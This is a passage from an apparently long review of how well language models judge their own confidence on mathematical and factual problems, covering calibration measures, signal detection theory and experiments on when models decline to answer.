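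Two months earlier, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, had trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to state its confidence in writing. They built a test called CalibratedMath from 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, such as rounding, finding remainders and continuing a sequence. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to its success rate on that type of problem. They then tested it on one set of multiplication and division problems and another set of questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100".

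On the questions with many right answers, GPT-3's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than its token probabilities (0.374) and a constant confidence chosen to suit the training problems (0.341). This was a hard test of calibration because GPT-3 typically got 65% of these questions right but only 21% of the training problems, so it had to state much higher confidence than in training. On multiplication and division, however, its stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than its token probabilities (0.104).

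To find out what GPT-3 had learned, Lin and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict GPT-3's success from the number of digits in a problem, the operation and the way the numbers were written. On multiplication and division, this model had a Brier score of 0.177, compared with 0.127 for GPT-3. On questions with many right answers, the scores were almost the same, at 0.297 and 0.290. Lin and colleagues concluded that rules of thumb based on these features could not fully explain GPT-3's performance, which is fair for multiplication and division but less clear for questions with many right answers.

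In another version of the experiment, GPT-3 had to express five levels of confidence with the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". The names worked slightly better than words ranging from "lowest" to "highest", so GPT-3's performance evidently did not depend on the ordinary English meanings of confidence words. On the functional view this is not a defect, because "tom" can mark reliable answers as well as "highest" can.

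### Tests of newer models

Chat models soon became the usual way to use language models, and their training made calibration harder. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, although a single adjustment that made their probabilities less extreme largely fixed this on three tests. Many researchers now rely on the confidence a model states, which is still usually too high. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.108, while the worst model's average confidence was nearly 60 percentage points above its accuracy. Because higher confidence still generally went with higher accuracy, the researchers used confidence to sort answers into groups, but they estimated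 accuracy by checking a sample from each group.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions that they had written themselves and kept private. The questions fell equally into spatial reasoning, mathematics, word lookup (what is the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter book?) and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and gave the probability that it was right. A volunteer also answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute for each.

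Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 when rounded. Gemini was the most accurate model, but Claude had a slightly better unrounded Brier score and a better ECE. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with 25% confidence every time. The table shows some of the results, with skill scores calculated from the accuracies and Brier scores.

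| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.48 |

The two leaders differ in their skill scores. Gemini got more questions right, so even a constant confidence equal to its accuracy would have scored fairly well, at 0.143. For Claude, a constant set the same way would have scored 0.182, so Claude's confidence improved its score more than Gemini's did. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative of the three.

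The random guesser is also a misleading standard. It gets a Brier score as good as 0.1875 only because its answers are wrong three quarters of the time, which makes them easy to predict. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that scored worse than that, but its confidence did carry information, because always reporting its average accuracy of 67.3% would have given it a worse score of 0.220. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clearly fails both this comparison and the one with the random guesser.

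The mathematical questions required several steps of exact calculation. One was to take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round to the nearest whole number. The root is 29.4448…, so the digit is 4 and the answer is 85. Someone who first rounded the root to 29.445 would use 5 and get 107. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated, and the volunteer got 88% right. Flash-Lite was poor at both accuracy and calibration. As with GSM8K, though, good calibration is easy for a model that gets almost everything right, so these 50 questions are a weak test of whether a model can spot its own mathematical errors.

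The overall scores also depend on the mix of questions, since a model could separate many right answers from wrong ones just by giving 25% confidence to the unknowable questions and high confidence to the mathematical ones. This counts under the functional view, but it is a modest ability. The models did give 25% to the unknowable questions, and some were underconfident on them because they guessed right far more than a quarter of the time.

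Proofs leave more room for error than four-choice questions. For the ProofGrid benchmark in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) removed consecutive steps from each of 200 proofs and asked 24 models to fill the gap. Each proof rewrites one expression into another using a given list of equations. If the list includes f(X) = X, for example, a step may replace f(a) with a. On average, a proof had about 19 steps, about 12 of them missing, and the model had about 25 equations to choose from. A program checked every step, so a plausible but incomplete argument earned no credit. A model could also reply that no valid steps would fill the gap, which was true of only seven proofs.

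Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95. Only three models had an ECE below 0.2:

| Model | Gaps filled correctly | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 62% | 0.27 |

Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 solved almost the same number of problems, but Gemini 3's calibration error was more than twice as large. Claude Opus 4.5 solved far fewer and was nearly as well calibrated as the leaders. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that "calibration is not a corollary of correctness". They suspect that the three best-calibrated models had extra training that tied confidence to correctness, but they have no direct evidence.

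DeepSeek-V3, one of the weaker models, classified 156 of the 200 gaps as impossible to fill, typically with a confidence of 4 out of 5. Explanations from models like this one often gave the problem's complexity as the reason for that verdict. The complexity was a sign that the models might fail, but they treated it as evidence that the problem had no solution, and so gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

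These ECE values are imperfect evidence for or against the functional view. They depend partly on how the researchers converted ratings into probabilities, and they do not measure how well a model's ratings separated its valid proofs from its invalid ones. An AUROC would have measured this without any conversion. GPT-5.2's ratings may have separated them somewhat, since its success rate at the highest rating was within one percentage point of 95%, well above its overall rate of 61%.

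### Forecasts on open conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues' study of open conjectures is the most demanding test so far, because no one knew the answers. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 conjectures, half of them little known and half moderately well known. It worked on them using web searches, computer calculations and parallel copies of itself, some of which reviewed other copies' work.

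The researchers cut the list from 100 conjectures to 87. They first removed eight that already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts. The model had found two of these solutions itself while preparing the list, and other people had published the other six, although the model had described five of those conjectures as open. The researchers then removed two conjectures that the model had "solved" only because of mistakes in the wording. One was that any function satisfying a certain equation and some other conditions must be quadratic. The wording allowed a parameter in the equation to be zero, which reduces the equation to 0 = 0, and the model gave a function with an x⁴ term as a counterexample. Finally, they removed three entries that did not make a clear claim that could be true or false.

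If the model's forecasts had been accurate, it would have settled about 54 of the remaining 87 conjectures instead of nine. It was overconfident at every level of confidence, which gave it an ECE of 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Excluding conjectures made little difference, as the Brier score for all 100 was 0.346.

The model does even worse against a constant forecast equal to its success rate of 0.103, which would have scored about 0.093. The model's skill score is

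1 − 0.351 / 0.093 ≈ −2.8

Its Brier score was almost four times that of a forecaster who gave it about a 10% chance of settling each conjecture.

Yet its AUROC was 0.714, because forecasts can be far too high and still be in a useful order. Dividing all 87 forecasts by six, so that 0.90 became 0.15 and 0.50 became 0.08, would leave the order and the AUROC unchanged but lower the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.090, slightly better than the constant. Most of the model's Brier score therefore came from forecasts that were too high. The gain over the constant would be tiny because the model gave most of the conjectures similar forecasts and failed at nearly all of them.

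The order of the forecasts could still help in deciding what to work on. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 0.75 or more (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only 17 conjectures would have seen four settled by choosing those with the highest forecasts, compared with about two on average by choosing at random.

Khaitan and colleagues also report that the model often went wrong by reducing a conjecture to a simpler statement and treating this as most of a proof. For example, it gave itself an 85% chance of proving that a certain curved surface has an index of four. It reduced the claim to two conditions on the signs of certain numbers but could not prove them. This mistake would inflate the forecasts, but they could still help rank conjectures if those that reduce neatly are also easier to finish proving.

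The evidence for good ranking is even weaker than nine successes would suggest, because the successes were not independent. One argument settled two related conjectures and another settled three, so the successes came from about six separate ideas. Resampling the conjectures in groups of related problems gave a 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance. Eight of the nine successes were among the little-known conjectures, so the study provides almost no evidence of how well the model ranks better-known ones.

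The model left out any conjecture that it gave less than a 50% chance, so we don't know whether its forecasts would have identified hopeless problems, which may be easier than ranking promising ones. Khaitan and colleagues also do not report how much effort it spent on each conjecture. If it spent more on those it had rated highly, its forecasts could have been partly self-fulfilling. Several of the Lean proofs assume geometric results that Lean's main mathematical library does not yet contain, so Lean verified only the arguments that build on them.

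### The weather forecaster

One objection to the functional view is that calibration can come from knowledge of the subject rather than self-knowledge. If it rains on 70% of the days when a forecaster says "70%", she knows a lot about the weather, but her forecasts don't show whether she understands herself. A model's confidence could likewise be accurate because the model has learned a lot about mathematical problems, such as that long multiplications often go wrong and that few people solve the last problem of an olympiad.

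A defender of the functional view can reply that the model is forecasting the success of its own answer. Unlike the chance of rain, the chance of success depends on who is making the forecast, since two models can have very different chances of solving the same problem. General knowledge about which problems are difficult may not be enough to make this forecast accurately. Lin and colleagues point out that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on questions such as 2 × 3 × 7. If it had copied the confidence of human writers, its confidence in its arithmetic would have been too high.

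This reply works better for forecasts made before an attempt than for judgements of a finished answer. Whether 70 is the right answer to a problem doesn't depend on who proposed it. Kadavath and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments, and add that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell whether it or someone else wrote a piece of text. A teacher who marks an unsigned exam paper may judge it accurately without realising that she wrote it herself years ago, and her judgement would hardly count as self-knowledge.

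Lin and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Such a model might lack the second-order representation that Steyvers and Peters describe, a separate evaluation of the internal states that led to a decision. Human confidence is usually thought to rest on this kind of representation. They suggest that language models may not form one unless their design includes it or a prompt asks for it.

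A defender of the functional view can accept all this and deny that it matters. Facts about oneself are still facts about the world, and Burnell and colleagues allow that metacognitive knowledge could be seen as a special case of world knowledge. A student who has learned from years of exam results that she is bad at geometry knows something about herself, even though her teacher has seen the same results. The functional view does not depend on whether another model could forecast a model's success equally well.

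But under the functional view, a system may score well on monitoring without examining any step of its own work. The simple statistical model that Lin and colleagues built from digit counts and operations predicted GPT-3's success on one group of problems almost as well as GPT-3's own stated confidence did. If engineers attached that model to GPT-3 and tested the two as one system, the system would count as having nearly the same monitoring ability on those problems. Someone who only needs to know which answers to check can accept this, but psychologists who want to compare a model's insight with a person's cannot.

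## The view that self-monitoring must be separated from mathematical skill

A strong student and a weak student sit the same exam, and each marks the answers she thinks are wrong. The strong student will probably do this better, even if both think equally hard about their work. She can try a second method or notice that a length has come out negative, while the weak student may know only that a problem looked difficult. Psychologists who study human confidence therefore do not take a high AUROC as proof of good self-monitoring until they have accounted for skill at the task. Applied to language models, their view is that a model monitors itself well if its confidence makes full use of the evidence it has, however little that is.

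Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses at random between two choices. She is right only by chance, so introspection could not tell her right answers from her wrong ones. Her AUROC will be close to 0.5, but only because she cannot do the task. Fleming and Lau also reconsider Kruger and Dunning's finding that the people who do worst on a test misjudge their performance most. Kruger and Dunning concluded that incompetence makes people unable to recognise it. But poor performers have less evidence to judge by, so their ratings would be less accurate even if they used that evidence perfectly.

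To decide between these explanations, a researcher has to know how good someone's confidence could have been, given their skill. Psychologists estimate this with signal detection theory.

### Signal detection theory

Suppose a model has to decide whether each of 1,000 mathematical statements is true or false, and half of them are true. Signal detection theory assumes that a single number, x, can represent the model's evidence that a statement is true. True statements tend to produce higher values of x than false ones, but the two groups overlap. For example, "91 is prime" is false, since 91 is 7 × 13, but it can produce a high x because 91 looks prime. In the simplest version of the theory, the values for true and false statements follow two bell curves of equal width, and the model answers "true" whenever x is above a cut-off called the criterion.

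The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures skill at the task. A researcher calculates it from the hit rate H, which is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of false statements that it calls true:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If the model calls 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones true, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. A more cautious model with the same evidence might call only 50% of the true statements and 2.3% of the false ones true. Its accuracy would be 74% instead of 84%, but its d′ would be 0 − (−2), which is also 2.

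The same evidence can also supply confidence, because an answer is probably right if x is far from the criterion. An ideal observer, in the theory's sense, bases its confidence on exactly the evidence it used for its answer. Suppose such an observer has a d′ of 2 and a criterion halfway between the peaks, and reports high confidence whenever x is more than one standard deviation from the criterion. It will get about 840 of the 1,000 statements right, and will be highly confident in about 500 of those right answers and 23 of its 160 wrong ones.

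A second model might give the same answers and also be highly confident in 500 of the right ones, but in 57 of the wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of only 1 would be highly confident in the same proportions of its right and wrong answers (59% and 36%), so the second model's meta-d′ would be 1. In general, meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings.

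Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency. The ideal observer has a ratio of 1 and the second model has a ratio of 0.5, although their answers are equally accurate. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the available evidence is lost between the answer and the confidence rating. Liu and colleagues note that the ratio can be above 1 if confidence draws on information that the answer did not use. A model might get such information by substituting its answer back into an equation.

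The theory also shows how much skill alone can raise AUROC. An ideal observer's monitoring is perfect at every skill level, but if it reports its confidence on a fine scale, its AUROC rises from 0.66 when its d′ is 1 (69% correct) to 0.80 when its d′ is 2 (84% correct) and 0.90 when its d′ is 3 (93% correct).

Data from people show the same pattern. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from two-choice visual experiments. AUROC was much higher on easy items than on hard ones, with an average effect size of 2.29 (0.8 usually counts as large), while the ratio was slightly lower on easy items (−0.18). *Measuring metacognitive performance* also finds that the ratio is not completely independent of skill, though the dependence may be weak enough to tolerate. The ratio is also noisy, with a day-to-day reliability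 of only 0.42 even with 400 trials a day. Rahnev warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 means lost evidence, because someone who keeps changing their standard for "very confident" would also get a low ratio.

Mixing easy and hard items can inflate the ratio as well as AUROC. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, reanalysed data from 31 people comparing the contrast of visual patterns. The average ratio was 0.18 higher when they included every contrast level than when they included only the level each person saw most often, although d′ was about the same. A problem set of mixed difficulty, such as MATH, would probably inflate the ratio too.

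### Two-choice tests of language models

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) used meta-d′ to test GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, none of which is now a leading model. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model did this for 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the other two.

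| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′/d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

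All nine ratios were below 1, but the models' confidence was clearly informative about whether their answers were correct. Within a single task, AUROC and the ratio mostly gave the same ranking of models, partly because the models were usually similar in skill.

AUROC was misleading when skill varied. DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on positive and negative sentences to 0.57 on the missing "the", but its ratio was about the same in both tasks (0.69 and 0.71), so the fall came mainly from its lower d′ rather than from worse monitoring. The models also used less of the five-point scale in the two later tasks, which may have lowered their AUROCs further. In one comparison, DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences had a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

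GPT-5's ratio barely changed across the three tasks, as expected if efficiency is a stable property of a model. Mistral's fell from 0.90 to 0.69, so a ratio from one task may not predict the ratio on another, let alone on mathematics. The confidence scale also matters. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applied meta-d′ to language models with different scales and found that more than 78% of the ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers.

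Researchers can apply the method to mathematics by turning multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues paired each right answer with each wrong option and calculated a version of the ratio for three older models. On mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, GPT-4's ratio was 0.36 when it stated its confidence and 0.72 when the researchers measured confidence by the agreement among its repeated answers. GPT-3.5's ratios were 0.32 and 0.61. The way confidence was obtained therefore affected the ratio more than the choice between these two models did.

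These ratios are suspiciously steady. GPT-3.5's ratio for stated confidence stayed between 0.319 and 0.328 on eight question sets, from mathematics to business ethics. Even with 20,000 sentences, the narrowest 95% interval that Servajean and Servajean report for a ratio is about 0.07 wide. Most of the eight question sets were much smaller, so sampling error alone should have produced more variation. Wang and colleagues take this kind of steadiness as evidence that they had separated monitoring from skill, but it may come from the fitting procedure.

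Offering two choices also changes the mathematics a model has to do. In the AIME problem about number bases, the answer is 70, the sum of the valid bases 21 and 49. A model choosing between 70 and 49 only needs to notice that 21 also works.

### Why the ratio fails on open-ended problems

Most mathematical problem sets ask for a number, an expression or a proof. The model doesn't have to sort problems into two kinds, so there are no hits and false alarms from which to calculate d′. If a researcher treated right and wrong answers as the two kinds and the model's confidence as its response, d′ would measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which meta-d′ already measures.

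In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) explains that both numbers then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1 however good or bad the monitoring is. In Cacioli's data, the small departures from 1 depended almost entirely on whether confidence varied more among wrong answers or among right ones. Servajean and Servajean are slightly more permissive. They say researchers can apply the method to open-ended questions by relabelling answers as correct or incorrect, but warn that its assumptions may no longer hold.

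Cacioli instead uses a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, which asks how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* compares this to a communication system, with confidence as the message. The uncertainty is an entropy, measured in bits. If an answer has probability p of being right, its entropy is

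h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. With a for the overall success rate, and wₖ and qₖ for the share of answers and the success rate at confidence level k, the measure is

normalised metacognitive information = [h(a) − Σₖ wₖ h(qₖ)] / h(a)

The numerator is the information that confidence gives about correctness, and the denominator is the uncertainty about correctness before confidence is known. The formula closely resembles Murphy's resolution divided by his uncertainty term, with entropy in place of variance.

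The invented Model B gets 80 of 100 problems right, so h(0.8) is 0.722 bits. All its answers at 0.95 confidence are right and all those at 0.60 are wrong, so no uncertainty remains at either level. Its normalised information is (0.722 − 0) / 0.722 = 1, the maximum. Model A scores 0 because it gives every answer a confidence of 0.80.

Suppose Model B had instead given 0.95 to ten of its 20 wrong answers. The upper level would hold 90 answers, 80 of them right, with an entropy of 0.503 bits. The lower level would still hold only wrong answers. The remaining uncertainty would be 0.9 × 0.503 = 0.453 bits, and the normalised information would be (0.722 − 0.453) / 0.722 = 0.37. The AUROC would be 0.75.

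This measure works for any kind of question, and miscalibration does not affect it as long as the confidence values distinguish the same groups of answers. But it does not fully separate monitoring from skill. In an example from Dayan, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 starts with 0.89 bits of uncertainty and its confidence carries only 0.052 bits, for a score of about 0.06. With a d′ of 2, the score would be about 0.19. The more skilled observer scores higher only because it has more evidence, since both use all of theirs. Dayan also offers a version that divides by the information an ideal observer with the same d′ would have. This corrects for skill much as the ratio does, but it requires a d′, which is not available for open-ended mathematics.

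### A conclusion revised twice

Cacioli's own study shows how much these measures depend on accurate grading. It tested four small open models on 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, for a total of 224,000 answers. The study based confidence on the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer.

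The first version of the paper used meta-d′/d′. The second version replaced this ratio with normalised information because Cacioli realised that the ratio was not meaningful for open-ended questions. This change reversed the main comparison between models. In the second version, the less accurate a model was on TriviaQA, the more informative its confidence appeared to be.

The third version corrected the grading. The original program accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or nearly exactly, so it often rejected correct answers given in longer sentences. For example, it would reject "The capital of France is Paris" if the list had only "Paris". People checked 1,200 answers and found that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The new program also accepts any answer that contains a listed answer. The table compares the results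 on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral's confidence fell from the most informative of the four models to the third. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence, because a third of all possible orderings would give a correlation at least that strong in one direction or the other.

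Several other findings held up. The most informative confidence on TriviaQA was still about twice as informative as the least. All four models' confidence was least informative on questions about science and technology. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered three models' accuracy but hardly changed how informative their confidence was.

The models with more informative confidence also gained more from selective prediction. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for the base Llama model and 17 for Gemma. This pattern is partly expected, because the gain and the information are both calculated from the same confidence and correctness data. The simpler AUROC ranked the four models in the same order as the new measure.

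The grading errors had made Mistral's confidence look better than it was. Perhaps its token probabilities partly predicted whether it would answer in a full sentence, and so which correct answers the program would reject. In mathematics, if a grading program rejects unsimplified fractions and a model is less confident when it leaves a fraction unsimplified, the model's confidence could similarly seem to predict its mathematical errors. In a further check of the corrected program, people judged 18.4% of the answers it rejected to be correct, and this share differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

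### Judging a solution and solving the problem

The psychologists assume that skill at a task supplies the evidence for judging answers to it. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4 and GPT-5 attempt 400 problems from GSM8K and 400 from MATH. Separately, each model read a step-by-step solution to each problem and had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. On MATH, GPT-5 gave the correct verdict for 70.5% of the problems it had solved and 24.6% of those it had not. For GPT-4, the figures were 61.5% and 23.0%.

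The large gap does not show that solving a problem helped GPT-5 find errors, because the figures also count correct reports that a solution had no error. GPT-5 gave such reports for 87.4% of the error-free MATH solutions, but identified the right step in only 7.4% of the solutions that contained an error. It would therefore score much higher on any group of problems with more error-free solutions. If 79% of the solutions were error-free for the problems it solved, and 21% for the problems it did not, the whole gap would appear even if GPT-5 judged both groups equally well. The real difference between these shares may be smaller, but easier problems probably do come with more correct solutions.

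Grading may have distorted the results as well. GPT-5 scored 97.4% on GSM8K but only 30.5% on MATH, which is far too low for a model of its strength. Answers to MATH problems are often expressions, so the researchers' answer matching may have rejected many correct ones. The 7.4% may also be too low. One solution for tan 315° had sine positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant, when the reverse is true. GPT-4 quoted this as the error but called it step 3. Steps in the answer key are numbered from zero, which made the error step 2, so GPT-4's verdict was marked wrong.

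The models also checked solutions they had not written, so the study measures how well models check mathematics in general. Checking their own solutions could be harder, because a misunderstanding that causes an error can also hide it. A model that wrongly treats sine as positive in the fourth quadrant when solving a problem will probably make the same mistake when checking its solution.

Monitoring may not be separable from skill as neatly in mathematics as in a visual experiment. Someone who sees a faint pattern for a tenth of a second cannot look again, so it makes sense to ask how well their confidence uses what they saw. A mathematical problem stays on the page, and a solver can check an answer by substituting it into the equation or trying a small case. These checks take mathematical skill, so a measure that removed every effect of that skill would also remove much of what makes a good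 mathematician's confidence accurate.

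## The view that confidence must govern what the model does

On the control view, a model is metacognitive only if its confidence affects what it does, because accurate doubts are no use to a solver that never acts on them. If such a model had 30% confidence in an answer, it would both report this and act on it, for example by checking the answer, declining to answer, trying another method or asking for help.

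On this view, changes in a model's behavior must also track the accuracy of its answers. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, describes control without monitoring, in which a system applies the same policy to its right and wrong answers. A model that declined every third problem would be an example. The battery adapts a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith, in which people answered questions and then chose whether to volunteer or withhold each answer. The key measure was how well those choices tracked the accuracy of the answers.

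### When declining pays

Declining is the easiest kind of control to study, because simple arithmetic shows when it pays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. As in Plaut and colleagues' scoring scheme, a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. An error costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

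p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at this threshold as 2, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.)

Scoring only correct answers is the same as setting t to 0. The expected score for answering is then p, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining whenever the guess has some chance of being right. A blind guess on the AIME has an expected score of a thousandth of a point. Suppose two models can each solve 60 of 100 problems and have a 10% chance on each of the others. If the first model declines those 40 and the second guesses, the first scores 60 and the second ranks higher with about 64, despite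 making 36 errors. If each error subtracted 3 points, the second model would score about −44.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH. Training often has the same flaw, because rewarding only correct answers does not penalise guessing, as Damani and colleagues also point out.

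### Telling models the penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer more sensibly when they know the penalty for an error. Ten models faced penalties of up to 100 points. At the highest penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident. The questions came from GSM8K, from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set written by experts.

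The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate, because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the decision rule to its stated confidence. They divided scores by the penalty plus one so that large penalties did not dominate the averages. On GPQA, GPT-5-nano's average would have risen from 0.16 to 0.26. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, it would have risen from −0.69 to −0.004. The second gain means less because declining every question would have scored 0, which none of the ten models beat even when the program applied the rule.

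The difficulty may come from combining several steps. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested older models such as GPT-4o with a rule under which a correct answer earned nothing and an error lost a point, so answering could never improve the score. The models declined only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. When the same scores applied to a gamble with no question to answer, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. Splitting the work into three prompts (answer, estimate confidence, decide) raised GPT-4o's score on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05 per question when each error lost 8 points. A single prompt that listed the same three steps did not help.

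### Training models to decline

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train this behaviour into Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, here about 17,000 mathematical ones, and training makes the kinds of response that earn high rewards more likely. In their first design, each prompt stated a randomly chosen t, and the reward followed the scoring rule above.

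This failed on the 2024 AIME, where the model's error and refusal rates barely depended on t. The model declined too often at t = 0, where declining never helps, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1.

The researchers then had a program decide whether to decline. The model gave an answer and a confidence c, and the program declined whenever c was below t. To keep the penalties finite, they changed the rewards to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining. Answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so it is still better than declining exactly when p is greater than t.

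During training, they averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The program answers at thresholds up to c and declines above it, and the declined part contributes c − c² to the average. A correct answer therefore earns c + (c − c²) = 2c − c², and a wrong one earns −c + (c − c²) = −c². With y for the outcome, as in the Brier score, both equal

y − (c − y)²

This is one point for a correct answer minus the squared error. If every threshold is equally likely, a model with a good Brier score therefore has confidence that leads to good decisions on average.

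Wu, Liu and colleagues also tried a reward that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. In another version, the confidence came from the critic, a second network that learns during training to predict the reward. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME. A right decision means giving a correct answer or withholding a wrong one, with the threshold t set to 0.5. The skill scores are calculated from the accuracies and Brier scores.

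| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier skill score | AUROC | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for correct answers only | 36.1% | 0.518 | −1.25 | 0.786 | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.161 | 0.33 | 0.902 | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, more weight on extreme thresholds | 36.4% | 0.179 | 0.23 | 0.854 | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.141 | 0.41 | 0.881 | 79.7% |
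| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.208 | 0.04 | 0.706 | 71.8% |

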